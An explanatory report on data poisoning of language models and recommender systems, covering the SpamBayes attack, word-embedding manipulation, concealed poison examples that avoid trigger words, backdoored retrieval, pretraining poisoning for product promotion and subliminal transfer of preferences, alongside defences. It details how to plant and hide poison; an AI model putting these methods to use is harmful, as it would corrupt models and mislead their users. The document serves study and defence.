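# Data poisoning of language models and recommender systems

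## What is data poisoning, and why are language models and recommenders both open to it?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through the data it learns from. Such a system learns its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules, so anyone who can add or alter some of the examples can change the behaviour. A poison example is one item that an attacker plants in the data. It can be a sentence, a document, a labelled example or a fake user's history.

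Language models and recommenders are especially exposed to data poisoning because strangers produce much of the data they learn from. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from a training corpus, which is text taken mostly from the public web. Recommenders choose which products, videos or news stories a site shows each visitor. They learn from interaction data, which is the record of users' clicks, views, ratings, purchases and reviews.

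Checking all this material is hard. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks for the US standards agency NIST, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion adjustable numbers may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. Developers collect that much by scraping a wide range of sources. Recommenders have less data, but their users' tastes shift with season and fashion. *Manipulating Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) points out that a filter that looks for odd accounts will therefore also catch real customers.

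Data poisoning differs from related attacks in when it happens and what the attacker changes. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the trained model alone and changes its input, such as by rewording a spam message until a filter lets it through. In model poisoning, the attacker directly alters the model's weights (the numbers set during training), for example by offering a doctored model for download. Vassilev and colleagues also distinguish indirect prompt injection, which includes planting text that a model retrieves while answering, such as a web page. Such text has an effect only when the model retrieves it. A poison example affects the model during training, so deleting it from the web later does not change a model that has already learned from it.

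A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger (a word, phrase or pattern). Vassilev and colleagues class backdoors as attacks that need control of both the training data and the later input. This seems too strict for text. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) used triggers such as the name of a product, which ordinary people type anyway, so the attacker doesn't need to control the input.

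### Early attacks

The theory of data poisoning predates the systems this report covers. In 1993, Michael Kearns and Ming Li bounded the error that an adversary could cause by controlling a given fraction of a training set. Recommender researchers were studying fake ratings by 2004, and by 2006 security researchers had misled programs that learned to recognise computer worms.

The best-known early demonstration on text was a 2008 attack on SpamBayes, an email filter with more than 700,000 downloads, described by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. SpamBayes counted how many spam and legitimate messages contained each word, and scored new mail from those counts. An organisation using it would retrain it regularly on incoming mail, so anyone who could email the organisation could affect the counts. Nelson and colleagues sent messages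 filled with ordinary words. The filter was trained on these messages as spam, so it learned to treat the words in them as evidence of spam. When attack messages made up 1% of a 10,000-message training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

The attack was larger than that 1% suggests, because the attack messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many tokens as all the original mail combined.

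A narrower version of the attack targeted a single future message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. In a mailbox of 5,000 messages, 300 attack emails changed how the filter classified 60% of 20 target messages, even when the attacker had guessed only 30% of the words in them. Nelson and colleagues then tried a defence that measured each new message's effect on the filter's accuracy before using it for training. The defence caught every broad attack message but could not distinguish the narrow ones from ordinary spam, because they affected only the filtering of a message that had not yet arrived.

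Later work applied poisoning to other types of machine learning model. In 2012 *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* applied it to a widely used type of classifier, and in 2017 Tianyu Gu and colleagues planted the first backdoors, in image classifiers. Attacks on neural models of text followed, including one in 2020 that changed the positions of words in a word embedding by adding text to its training corpus.

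### Word embeddings

Like SpamBayes, word embeddings depend on counts, though less visibly. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, chosen so that related words lie close together. The numbers are derived from co-occurrence counts, which measure how often two words appear near each other in a corpus, usually with more weight given to nearer pairs. The table below shows invented counts for three words and three neighbours.

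| | cup | drink | road |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| tea | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| lorry | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Each row already works as a crude embedding. The usual way to compare two rows is cosine similarity, which for counts runs from 0 (no shared neighbours) to 1 (the same proportions throughout). Multiply the rows entry by entry, add up, and divide by the lengths of the two rows:

$$\cos(\text{coffee},\text{tea}) = \frac{8\cdot 6 + 6\cdot 8 + 1\cdot 0}{\sqrt{8^2+6^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{6^2+8^2+0^2}} = \frac{96}{10.05 \times 10} \approx 0.96$$

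The same calculation for "coffee" and "lorry" gives 0.16. If somebody then publishes text that puts "lorry" next to "cup" six times, the lorry row becomes 6, 1, 9, and its similarity to "coffee" rises to 0.58.

Real vocabularies run to hundreds of thousands of words and most pairs never meet, so practical methods squeeze the table into short vectors. GloVe, the method of Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, does this openly. It looks for vectors $w_i$ and $\tilde w_j$ that satisfy, as nearly as possible,

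$$w_i \cdot \tilde w_j + b_i + \tilde b_j \approx \log X_{ij}$$

where $X_{ij}$ is the co-occurrence count of words $i$ and $j$ and the $b$ terms are adjustable offsets, one for each word in each role. The fit gives rare pairs less weight than common ones, and pairs that never occur no weight at all. Meaning enters through ratios of counts. In a corpus of 6 billion tokens, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to turn up near "ice" as near "steam", "gas" was about 12 times as likely near "steam", and "water" showed little preference.

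The other popular method, word2vec's skip-gram, never builds a table. It slides a window along the text and adjusts the vectors until they can tell real word pairs from random ones. In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that it arrives at a table of counts all the same. If the vectors are long enough to fit perfectly, the best solution is

$$w \cdot c = \log \frac{\#(w,c)\,|D|}{\#(w)\,\#(c)} - \log k$$

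Here $\#(w,c)$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs with neighbour $c$, $\#(w)$ and $\#(c)$ are their total counts, $|D|$ is the number of pairs in the corpus and $k$ is a setting of the method. The first term, pointwise mutual information, compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. In the toy table, "coffee" occurs with "cup" 8 times against 5.4 expected by chance, which gives $\log 1.49 \approx 0.40$. It occurs with "road" once against 3.8 expected, which gives $-1.35$. Every quantity on the right-hand side except $k$ is a count, and anyone whose text enters the corpus adds to those counts.

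### Collaborative filtering

Recommenders mostly use collaborative filtering, which recommends items to a user based on the behaviour of users with similar records. The data form a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. In this invented table, Dev has not seen Film B.

| | Film A | Film B | Film C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Cleo | 1 | 3 | 4 |
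| Dev | 4 | ? | 2 |

A neighbourhood method looks for the users most like Dev. Ana gave Films A and C the same ratings as Dev did, and she gave Film B a 5, so the method predicts a 5 for Dev.

Matrix factorisation instead gives every user and every item a short vector, chosen so that the product of a user's vector and an item's vector reproduces the known rating. With two numbers per vector, Film A can be (2, 0), Film B (2, 1) and Film C (0, 2). Ana is then (2, 1), since $2\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 0 = 4$ for Film A, and the same calculation gives 5 for Film B and 2 for Film C. Ben is (1, 2) and Cleo (0.5, 2). Dev's two known ratings fix Dev's vector at (2, 1), so the predicted rating for Film B is $2\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 1 = 5$. Real data has no such exact fit, so the method minimises the squared gap between predicted and actual ratings over all the cells users have filled. It then ranks each user's unrated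 items by predicted score and shows the top K.

The vectors save no space in a table this small. But a site with a million users and 100,000 items has a table of 100 billion cells, and giving each user and item a vector of 50 numbers would summarise it in 55 million numbers.

Both word embeddings and matrix factorisation compress a large table of counts or ratings into short vectors, and strangers supply the table's contents. The two are similar enough to share methods. *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding* (2018) treats GloVe and word2vec as matrix factorisation, and Levy and Goldberg suggested adapting training techniques from collaborative filtering for words. *Clinical Concept Embeddings Learned from Massive Sources of Multimodal Medical Data* (2018) notes that word-embedding algorithms apply to any data in which co-occurrences can be counted. Compression also spreads the effect of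 a change, because altering a few cells moves a vector that helps to set every other value in its row or column. Attackers exploit this by adding fake user profiles.

The parallel has limits. Classic embeddings give each word a single vector, while later models such as BERT usually give it several, depending on the sentence around it. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) compares the two kinds. Researchers have no formula like Levy and Goldberg's to predict how a large chatbot will respond to planted text, so they have to train models and measure the response. Recommenders now also include neural networks and methods that walk along a graph of users and items. These newer systems still depend on patterns in data that outsiders help to write.

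### The threat model

Security researchers describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and means.

Most attackers of recommenders want to promote a target item or demote a rival's. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, attribute such attacks mainly to product vendors. Other attackers want to degrade the whole system, which would benefit a competing platform. Similarly, an attacker may want a language model to write more or less favorably about a subject or to produce worse output overall, and may also want to plant a backdoor. Degrading the whole system is the easiest goal to notice because it lowers the operator's routine accuracy figures, while the narrower goals can leave those figures almost unchanged.

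An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know the model and all its training data, to black-box, where they have access to neither the model nor its full training data. Grey-box covers everything in between. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* assumed it to analyze the worst case, but called the assumption generally unrealistic. A more realistic attacker gathers similar data and trains a surrogate model on it to predict how the victim's model will respond.

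An attacker's capability depends mostly on how much data they can add. For recommenders, Nguyen and colleagues count the number of fake users (the attack size) and the number of ratings each one gives (the profile size). For text, the measure may be the number of poison examples or their share of the corpus, and the choice can change how alarming a result looks. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues added 50 examples to a training set of about 67,000, which is under 0.1%. The SpamBayes attack made up 1% of the training messages but a far larger share of the words. Some attackers also cannot choose the label that goes with their data. Nelson and colleagues' attack worked even though they assumed that the filter would always learn from attack mail as spam.

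### The attack as an optimisation problem

An attacker who knew everything would face a well-defined problem, with one optimisation nested inside another. In the notation of Wallace and colleagues, slightly rearranged:

$$\min_{D_{\text{poison}}} L_{\text{adv}}\big(D_{\text{adv}};\,\theta^*\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}\big(D_{\text{clean}} \cup D_{\text{poison}};\,\theta\big)$$

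The right-hand part is the victim's ordinary training, which finds the weights $\theta$ that give the lowest error on the clean data and the poison together. In the left-hand part, the attacker picks poison examples so that the trained weights do well on the attacker's own measure, $L_{\text{adv}}$. The attacker computes this measure on a set of test cases $D_{\text{adv}}$, such as hostile reviews of a certain film that the attacker wants the model to classify as favourable. Wang and colleagues use the same two-level formulation for recommenders, with the interactions of fake users as the poison.

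Nobody can solve this exactly for a model of realistic size. Scoring one candidate set of poison examples means training the model to the end, and the next candidate means training it again. The candidates are practically endless, since a ten-word sentence drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words can take about $10^{47}$ forms. Words and clicks are also all-or-nothing. An attacker can make a pixel slightly darker, but there is no point halfway between two words, so the calculus that suggests a direction of improvement cannot simply be followed. (SpamBayes was an exception. The score of one word did not affect the score of another, and Nelson and colleagues could work out the ideal attack message on paper.)

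Attackers therefore approximate. Neural networks train in small steps, each of which moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_t} L_{\text{train}}\big(D_{\text{clean}} \cup D_{\text{poison}};\,\theta_t\big)$$

with $\eta$ as the step size. Wallace and colleagues take one such step with the candidate poison included, see what it does to $L_{\text{adv}}$, and use the answer as a forecast of the full training run. The forecast can be wrong, so they judged the finished poison examples on models that they trained separately.

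When an attack fails in an experiment, the system may be robust, or the approximation may have been poor and a better search would have succeeded. It is just as easy to overestimate the threat from a successful attack, because many experiments give the attacker knowledge that an outsider would not have.

### Measuring success

The standard measure for attacks on text is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs. Wallace and colleagues took 100 negative sentences containing the trigger and counted how many the poisoned model labelled positive. They ran the same test on an unpoisoned model, since clean models make mistakes too. They also reported accuracy on ordinary inputs, which fell by at most 0.1 percentage points, from 94.8% to 94.7%. A high success rate would mean much less if the model also did badly on ordinary inputs, because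 its owner would probably notice and retrain it.

Researchers usually measure an attack on a recommender by the target item's hit ratio, the share of users whose top K recommendations include that item. If the item appears in the top ten for 20 of 1,000 users before an attack and for 150 afterwards, its hit ratio rises from 2% to 15%. The hit ratio depends heavily on K, since reaching the top fifty is much easier than reaching the top five, and on how popular the item was before the attack.

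## How can added text change what a word means to a model?

Since a word embedding represents meaning by position, an attacker who adds text to the corpus can change a word's meaning by moving it closer to other words. Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Humpty Dumpty*, measured how much text an attacker would need for this, and what the move would do to programs that rely on the embedding. (The title refers to the Lewis Carroll character who says that words mean whatever he chooses.)

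### Two kinds of closeness

Two words have first-order proximity if they occur together, like "iced" and "coffee". They have second-order proximity if they occur with the same other words, whether or not they occur with each other. In the earlier toy table, "coffee" and "tea" had very similar rows, although the table didn't count how often the two words occurred together.

Synonyms often appear near the same words (second-order proximity) but rarely near each other. People seldom write "horrible" next to "terrible", for example, because one of the two would be redundant. Schuster and colleagues ranked words by their pointwise mutual information with "horrible", which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance, and "terrible" came 3,675th. Yet it was among the three nearest neighbours of "horrible" in a GloVe embedding they trained on Wikipedia.

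GloVe records both kinds. By default it adds each word's two vectors, $w_u$ (as a word) and $\tilde w_u$ (as a neighbour), to get the final vector $e_u$. Multiplying out the product for two words gives

$$e_u \cdot e_v = \big(w_u \cdot \tilde w_v + \tilde w_u \cdot w_v\big) + \big(w_u \cdot w_v + \tilde w_u \cdot \tilde w_v\big)$$

GloVe fits the products in the left-hand bracket to the logarithm of the co-occurrence count, so that bracket measures first-order proximity. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan conjectured in 2015 that the right-hand bracket measures second-order proximity. Word2vec's skip-gram normally keeps only the $w$ vectors, which leaves $w_u \cdot w_v$ and therefore mostly second-order proximity.

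### Predicting distance from counts

Counting and training on Wikipedia took about four hours, which is too long to repeat for every candidate text. Schuster and colleagues therefore looked for an expression that they could calculate from the counts alone and that would rise and fall with closeness in the trained embedding. They start with a discounted count:

$$M_{uv} = \max\{\log X_{uv} - B_u - B_v,\ 0\}$$

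Here $X_{uv}$ is the co-occurrence count, and $B_u$ and $B_v$ are larger for common words, which co-occur with almost everything. The row $M_u$ lists the discounted counts of word $u$ with every word in the vocabulary. The two kinds of proximity and their average are then

$$s_1 = \frac{M_{uv}}{N_{uv}}, \qquad s_2 = \cos(M_u, M_v), \qquad s = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{2}$$

where $N_{uv}$ is a scaling factor, calculated from the two words' total counts, that keeps $s_1$ between 0 and 1. Two words that never meet but keep identical company have $s_1 = 0$ and $s_2 = 1$, so $s = 0.5$. The average worked best for GloVe, and $s_2$ alone worked best for skip-gram.

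$s_1$ should matter because GloVe fits its vectors to the counts directly. $s_2$ should also matter, because the part of GloVe's error that involves $w_u$ depends on the corpus only through the counts in word $u$'s row. Two words with the same row therefore have the same best-fitting vectors, so training places them close together even if they never co-occur.

Schuster and colleagues checked the expression on 250,000 pairs of common words. For GloVe, closeness in the embedding had a correlation of 0.47 with $s_1$, 0.53 with $s_2$ and 0.56 with their average. For skip-gram, the highest correlation was 0.47. These correlations are moderate, and even the 0.56 accounts for only about a third of the variation between pairs.

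But an attacker only needs to know that raising $s$ for one chosen pair will bring those two words together, not how close every pair will be. When Schuster and colleagues changed the counts and retrained, increases in $s$ produced roughly proportional increases in cosine similarity. This is better evidence that the attack works than the correlations are.

The expression replaces the inner training run in the attacker's optimisation problem. The attacker picks a goal, such as making one word the nearest neighbour of another, and searches for a small change in the counts that raises $s$ enough to achieve it. The search took a few minutes per word. The attacker then adds text that produces those counts and waits for the victim to train on it.

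Being able to delete text as well as add it hardly helped. In a test on three pairs of words, including "war" and "peace", an attacker with both powers raised $s$ to almost exactly the same level as one who could only add. (An attacker with access to the finished model needs no text at all, as Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) showed in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* by editing a single word's vector.)

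### How far words moved

The main benchmark used 100 random pairs of fairly common words. For each pair, Schuster and colleagues tried to move one word's embedding next to the other's by adding at most 1,250 sequences of up to 11 words. This added fewer than 14,000 words per pair to a corpus of more than a billion. They then trained new embeddings and checked where the first word ranked among the second word's neighbours.

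| Embedding method | Sequences per pair | Median rank before | Median rank after | Pairs in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 1,250 | 192,073 | 2 | 72 |
| Skip-gram | 1,250 | 182,550 | 37 | 35 |
| Skip-gram | 2,500 | 182,550 | 10 | 49 |
| Continuous bag-of-words | 1,250 | 219,691 | 204 | 25 |
| Continuous bag-of-words | 2,500 | 219,691 | 26 | 35 |

The vocabulary had 400,000 words, so a rank near 200,000 is expected for two unrelated words. Nobody had shown that continuous bag-of-words, another version of word2vec, factorises a table of counts, but the attack still worked on it, though less well. The medians for word2vec make the attack look more successful than it was, because at 1,250 sequences most of the moved words still missed the top ten.

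A real attacker would rarely have the victim's exact corpus. Schuster and colleagues therefore repeated the GloVe attack using counts from a random 10% of Wikipedia's articles, while the victim trained on all of them. The median rank was again 2, and 79 of the 100 words reached the top ten. Wrong guesses about the victim's training settings made little difference.

Guessing the wrong algorithm mattered much more. An attack calculated for GloVe left the median word at rank 152 in a skip-gram embedding, and an attack calculated for skip-gram left it at 110 in a GloVe embedding. Both attacks moved the words a very long way from their starting ranks, but fewer than 20 of the 100 words reached the top ten in either case.

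The 10% test also slightly favors the attacker, because a random sample of the victim's own corpus has nearly the same proportions as the whole. In a harder test, the attacker had only Wikipedia text, while the victim trained on a mixture of Wikipedia and general web pages. The median rank was still 2, and 68 words ranked in the top ten.

### Effects on search, name recognition and translation

A shift in an embedding matters only if a program uses it. Schuster and colleagues tested their attack on three such programs without tailoring it to the details of any of them.

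The first test targeted a search engine for CVs. Recruiters' search engines often add related words to a query, and some take these from the nearest neighbours in an embedding. The attacker is a job applicant who puts an invented word in a CV and poisons the embedding so that the word becomes a neighbour of a term such as "iOS". A search for "iOS" then also searches for the invented word, which no other CV contains. Search engines typically give extra weight to rare words, which pushes the CV further up the results.

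The test used about 2,000 CVs and 700 job titles from a mailing list for security professionals, with 18 search terms. In GloVe, the invented word became the nearest neighbour for 61% of the terms with an average of 211 added sequences, and for 94% with an average of 661. In skip-gram, it was the nearest neighbour for only 39%, with an average of 215 sequences.

In successful attacks where the engine added one neighbour per word, the CV's median rank rose from 88 to 1 in searches for the single term and from 103 to 6 in searches for a full job title. When the engine added five neighbours per word, the CV ranked lower, at 10 and 14 respectively.

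Schuster and colleagues promoted only CVs that already contained the search term, so their test shows that an applicant can overtake other plausible candidates, but not that someone with no relevant experience would reach the first page. They also compared the attack with a simpler trick, adding a real neighbour of the search term to the CV ("Android" for "iOS"). Poisoning gave ranks 2.5 times better on average.

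Schuster and colleagues next tested programs that find names in text and label them as people, places, companies and so on. They trained an embedding on about 45 million tweets and built two such programs. One used only the embedding, while the other also used spelling and a contextual model of the surrounding text. The test set contained about 65 company names that neither program had seen labelled as companies in training.

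To hide a company, one attack moved its name's vector towards those of place names and away from those of other companies. To make a company more visible, another moved an invented name's vector towards those of well-known companies. The experiment then used the invented name's vector for all the test names.

| | Embedding only | Embedding, spelling and context |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding: names recognised as companies | 5 → 1 | 12 → 6 |
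| Hiding: names mislabelled as places | 4 → 22 | 4 → 19 |
| Promoting: names recognised as companies | 0 → 18 | 7 → 25 |

These results come from the largest attacks. Attacks to hide a name added up to half as many sequences as the name had appearances in the corpus, with a limit of 5,000, and attacks to promote a name added up to 2,500. A promotion attack a tenth of that size still raised the counts from 0 to 8 and from 7 to 13.

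Both programs were already poor at recognising unfamiliar companies, so the hiding attack had few correct answers to undo. The mislabelled places are stronger evidence that the poisoning worked. Spelling and context gave only limited protection, and the programs' overall accuracy barely changed, so a routine check would probably have missed the attack.

The last test was word-for-word translation. A developer uses 5,000 known word pairs to find a linear transformation from English vectors to those of another language, such as Spanish. The translation of an English word is the Spanish word whose vector is nearest to the transformed English vector. Schuster and colleagues invented a word for each of 50 real English words and moved its vector next to the real word's by adding text only to the English corpus.

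When the system translated a real word correctly, it gave the word's invented partner the same translation 72% of the time in Spanish, 58% in Italian and 51% in German. A single attack on the English embedding affected translation into all three languages, and the attacker didn't need to know which translation method the victim used.

### Filtering out unnatural text

The added sequences were mostly ungrammatical, so a defender could try to filter them out by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. On tweets, a filter based on GPT-2 (a 2019 language model from OpenAI) removed 80% of the added sequences but also 20% of the real corpus. Losing that many real tweets is a serious drawback for a developer who wants informal language, and most of the lost tweets would contain slang or unusual phrasing.

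Schuster and colleagues then wrote more fluent sequences. These needed about twice as much added text to achieve the same goal, but they were much harder to filter out. The filter would have had to discard 70% of the real corpus to remove 80% of these sequences.

They also simulated a filter that threw away the less likely half of the text. This worked well against the original attack, where more than half of the invented words became so rare that training left them out of the vocabulary. But with the more fluent text, the median rank of the invented words only fell from 1 to 2.

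The experiment was small, with 2 million tweets and 20 target words, and GPT-2 is weak by current standards. A newer model might separate real from planted text better, although an attacker could also write the planted text with a newer one. Monitoring word frequencies looked less promising than measuring perplexity, because new words appear on Twitter constantly and the attacks changed the counts of existing words only slightly.

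### What carries over to contextual language models

Chatbots update each token's vector at every layer based on the surrounding text, so "May" the month and "may" the verb end up with different vectors. The exact results of *Humpty Dumpty* therefore apply only to static embeddings, which keep one vector per word, but there is good evidence that co-occurrence still shapes what larger models learn.

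In the internal vectors of large language models, for example, the months of the year form a circle. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) traced this circle to how often pairs of months occur together in text, which depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. They derived the circle mathematically from this pattern for word embeddings and found closely matching shapes in large language models.

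Karkada and colleagues also deleted every count of one month appearing with another from a table based on Wikipedia. The resulting embedding still placed the months in a circle in the right order (leaving out the ambiguous "May"), because words such as "ski" and "beach" also carry information about the season. An attacker would therefore probably find it hard to rearrange a whole family of well-established words. A new product name or an invented word has no such associations, and invented words were the ones that Schuster and colleagues could place with a few hundred sequences.

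Co-occurrence also matters for facts. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 25 kinds of fact, such as which city is the largest in a country. They counted how often the two halves of each fact appeared together in the training data of three open models, then tested whether a single linear transformation could map the model's vector for one half to its vector for the other.

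Such a transformation consistently existed once the two terms in pairs of a given kind had appeared together enough times on average. The threshold was about 1,000 times for one model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), 2,000 for another with 6 billion, and 4,000 for one with 1 billion. Whether the terms appeared together early or late in training made no difference.

A correlation between how often words co-occur and which facts a model predicts doesn't show that one causes the other, because facts that people mention often may differ in other ways. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) studies 32 older models similar to BERT, using methods that estimate causal effects from observational data. It concludes that co-occurrence does influence which facts the models predict.

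A model can learn that two words go together without learning the fact that links them. Xiao Zhang (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, found that models fine-tuned on a small amount of text tend to learn the co-occurrence, which helps them answer simple questions but doesn't help much with reasoning. Planted associations might therefore affect a quick answer about a product more than a reasoned comparison.

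Context can also help an attacker. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) tested programs that suggest the next piece of code, including one based on GPT-2. Adding a few specially made files to the training corpus changed the suggestions in contexts the attacker chose. The attacker could even target one developer's files, whereas moving a word in a static embedding changes it for every user.

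Many search engines now turn the whole query and each passage into an embedding and rank the passages by how well the two match. In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) poisoned the question-and-passage pairs used to train such a system. They also planted about 10,000 passages in the collection it searches, or 0.048% of the 21 million total. The system then ranked the planted passages highly when a query contained a trigger that people often type by accident, and it worked normally otherwise.

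Like the CV attack, this one requires access to both the training data and the searched collection. Some newer work, including *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024), uses the term "corpus poisoning" to mean planting documents only in the searched collection, which leaves the model unchanged.

The closest parallel to *Humpty Dumpty* in large language models is an attempt to make a model favour one name over another. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, adding to the training data a little text that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured rival than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

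Without poison, the largest model preferred the favoured name 52.5% of the time. This rose to 63.7% when poison made up just 0.001% of the training tokens, and to 71.5% at 0.1%. Most of the effect disappeared when Graf and colleagues fine-tuned the model on clean data to follow instructions. The model with 0.1% poison fell to 54.0%, against 51.3% for a clean model with the same fine-tuning. With only 20 test questions for each pair of rivals, a gap that small could be due to chance. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the shift.

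An earlier experiment suggests that this kind of poison can still affect larger models. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on data that was 0.1% poison. The poison promoted certain products and stated false facts. After fine-tuning for helpfulness and safety, the models still leaned consistently towards the planted answers. The two teams used different fine-tuning data and different test questions, and either difference could explain why their results disagree. Both teams planted explicit claims as questions and answers, which give a model much more to learn from than the word counts that *Humpty Dumpty* altered.

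## Can poisoned text be hidden from someone who looks for it?

Much poisoned text is easy to find once someone knows what to look for. Schuster and colleagues, for example, had to add text containing a word to move that word in an embedding. A developer who notices that a model always praises a certain film could search the training data for the film's title and delete whatever looks wrong.

Wallace and colleagues designed poison examples that a search for the trigger phrase would miss, because the examples share no words, or even pieces of words, with the phrase. They call the examples "concealed" only in this sense, and someone who read them one by one might still find them odd.

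### How an example can work without the trigger

A neural network uses the same weights for every input, so training it on one sentence also changes how it responds to others. An invented classifier, for example, gives each word two numbers and adds them up separately over a sentence. It then multiplies each total by its own weight and adds the results to get a score. A score above zero means a favourable film review. The film's title has the numbers (1, 1) and both weights are −0.5, so the title lowers a sentence's score by 1.

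An attacker now adds two examples labelled as favourable, one containing a word with the numbers (1, 0) and the other a word with the numbers (0, 1). Training on the first example raises the first weight, and training on the second raises the second. If both weights reach 0.1, the title adds 0.2 to a sentence's score, even though neither example contains the title. In a classifier this small, the scores of many other words would change too. A large network can change its response to one phrase with much less effect on its response to others.

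The attacker still has to find examples that push the weights the right way. Wallace and colleagues score each candidate with the one-step forecast described earlier. To a first approximation, one step on a poison example $p$ changes the attacker's measure by

$$\Delta L_{\text{adv}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) \cdot \nabla L_{\text{train}}(p;\theta)$$

Each gradient $\nabla$ lists how much an error would change if each weight changed slightly. The product is large when learning $p$ moves the weights in roughly the direction the attacker wants. Because it compares directions of weight changes rather than words, an example can produce a large product without sharing any words with the trigger.

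The forecast requires weights that a real attacker can't see. Wallace and colleagues therefore looked for examples that worked well across several models they had trained themselves, then tested those examples on new models. All these models had the same architecture, so the experiments don't show whether the examples would work on a different one. Wallace and colleagues argue that an attacker can often guess the architecture, but they acknowledge that the attack requires some knowledge of the victim's training data.

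When Wallace and colleagues plotted the model's internal vectors, many poison examples were further from sentences about the film than ordinary training examples were. So the idea that the model represents poison examples as near-copies of those sentences doesn't seem to fully explain the attack.

### Results on three tasks

Wallace and colleagues first tested concealed examples on RoBERTa, a language model they fine-tuned to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. After they added 50 poisoned examples without the trigger phrase to the 67,439 in the training set, the model labelled 49% of negative sentences about a James Bond film as positive. With 50 examples that contained the trigger phrase, the figure was 100% for the film and for two other phrases. Concealment lowered the success rate by different amounts for different phrases. Accuracy on other sentences barely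 changed.

Most of those 67,439 examples are sentence fragments. Fewer than 7,000 are whole sentences, and the 50 poison examples were about 0.7% of these, ten times their share of the full training set.

In the second test, Wallace and colleagues tried to make a language model write negative text about an Apple phone. They fine-tuned the model on about 50,000 Reddit comments, prompted it with the phone's name 100 times, and read what it wrote. With 150 concealed poisoned examples, nearly 20% of the continuations were negative. Even unconcealed examples had little effect when there were fewer than 50.

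The concealed examples that Wallace and colleagues published from this test are readable complaints about other technology products. Some of the effect may therefore be ordinary generalisation, with the model becoming more negative about the phone because it was trained on complaints about similar products. A search for the phone's name would miss such text, and a human reader might too, because complaints about gadgets are common online.

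The third test was German-to-English translation, with a training set of 160,239 sentence pairs. The attack tried to make the model translate the German for "iced coffee" as "hot coffee". Translation is harder to corrupt because each input allows few correct outputs. With more than 30 unconcealed examples, the attack still worked every time, but concealed examples began to work only above 50. With up to 150 concealed examples, some of them repeats, the attack succeeded on more than 40% of the 36 test sentences.

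For this test, Wallace and colleagues relaxed their rule and let the poison examples contain the word "coffee", though not "iced" or "hot". A search for "coffee" would therefore have found them, along with every harmless sentence containing the word.

### Finding the concealed examples

The simplest defence that Wallace and colleagues tried was to stop training early. Accuracy on ordinary sentences rose quickly, then levelled off, while the attack's success rose more slowly. Stopping before accuracy peaked therefore reduced the poison's effect but left the model somewhat less accurate. They showed this with poisoned examples that were not concealed. A developer who doesn't know about the attack can't measure its success, and so has no good way to decide when to stop.

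The other two defences rank the training examples so that a person can inspect the most suspicious first. One ranks them by perplexity under GPT-2, because many concealed examples are garbled. Inspecting the top 622 whole sentences, about 9% of the total, turned up 18 of the 50 poison examples, compared with the four or five expected from a random sample of that size. The ranking did no better because film critics also write strange sentences, so many genuine reviews had high perplexity.

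The other ranking assumes that the developer already knows the trigger. It orders training examples by how close they are, in the model's internal vectors, to the sentences about the film that the model gets wrong. Inspecting the first 1,555 sentences, or 22% of the total, found 42 of the 50 poison examples and left eight in the data. A random 22% would have contained about 11. Reading 1,555 short sentences would take one person about a day, but 22% of a chatbot's training text is too much for anyone to read.

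### Preferences that pass through unrelated text

Concealed examples are often garbled or mislabeled, so a careful reader may notice them. Researchers later asked whether poison could leave nothing suspicious in any single example. Their work built on subliminal learning, first described in 2025, in which a "student" language model trains on the output of a "teacher" model and picks up a preference that the output never mentions. For example, a teacher with a preference for owls can pass it on through lists of numbers alone (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*).

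The size of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when training could change all of its weights, and 87% of the time when training adjusted only a very small add-on and left the original weights alone. Developers often use such add-ons because they cost less.

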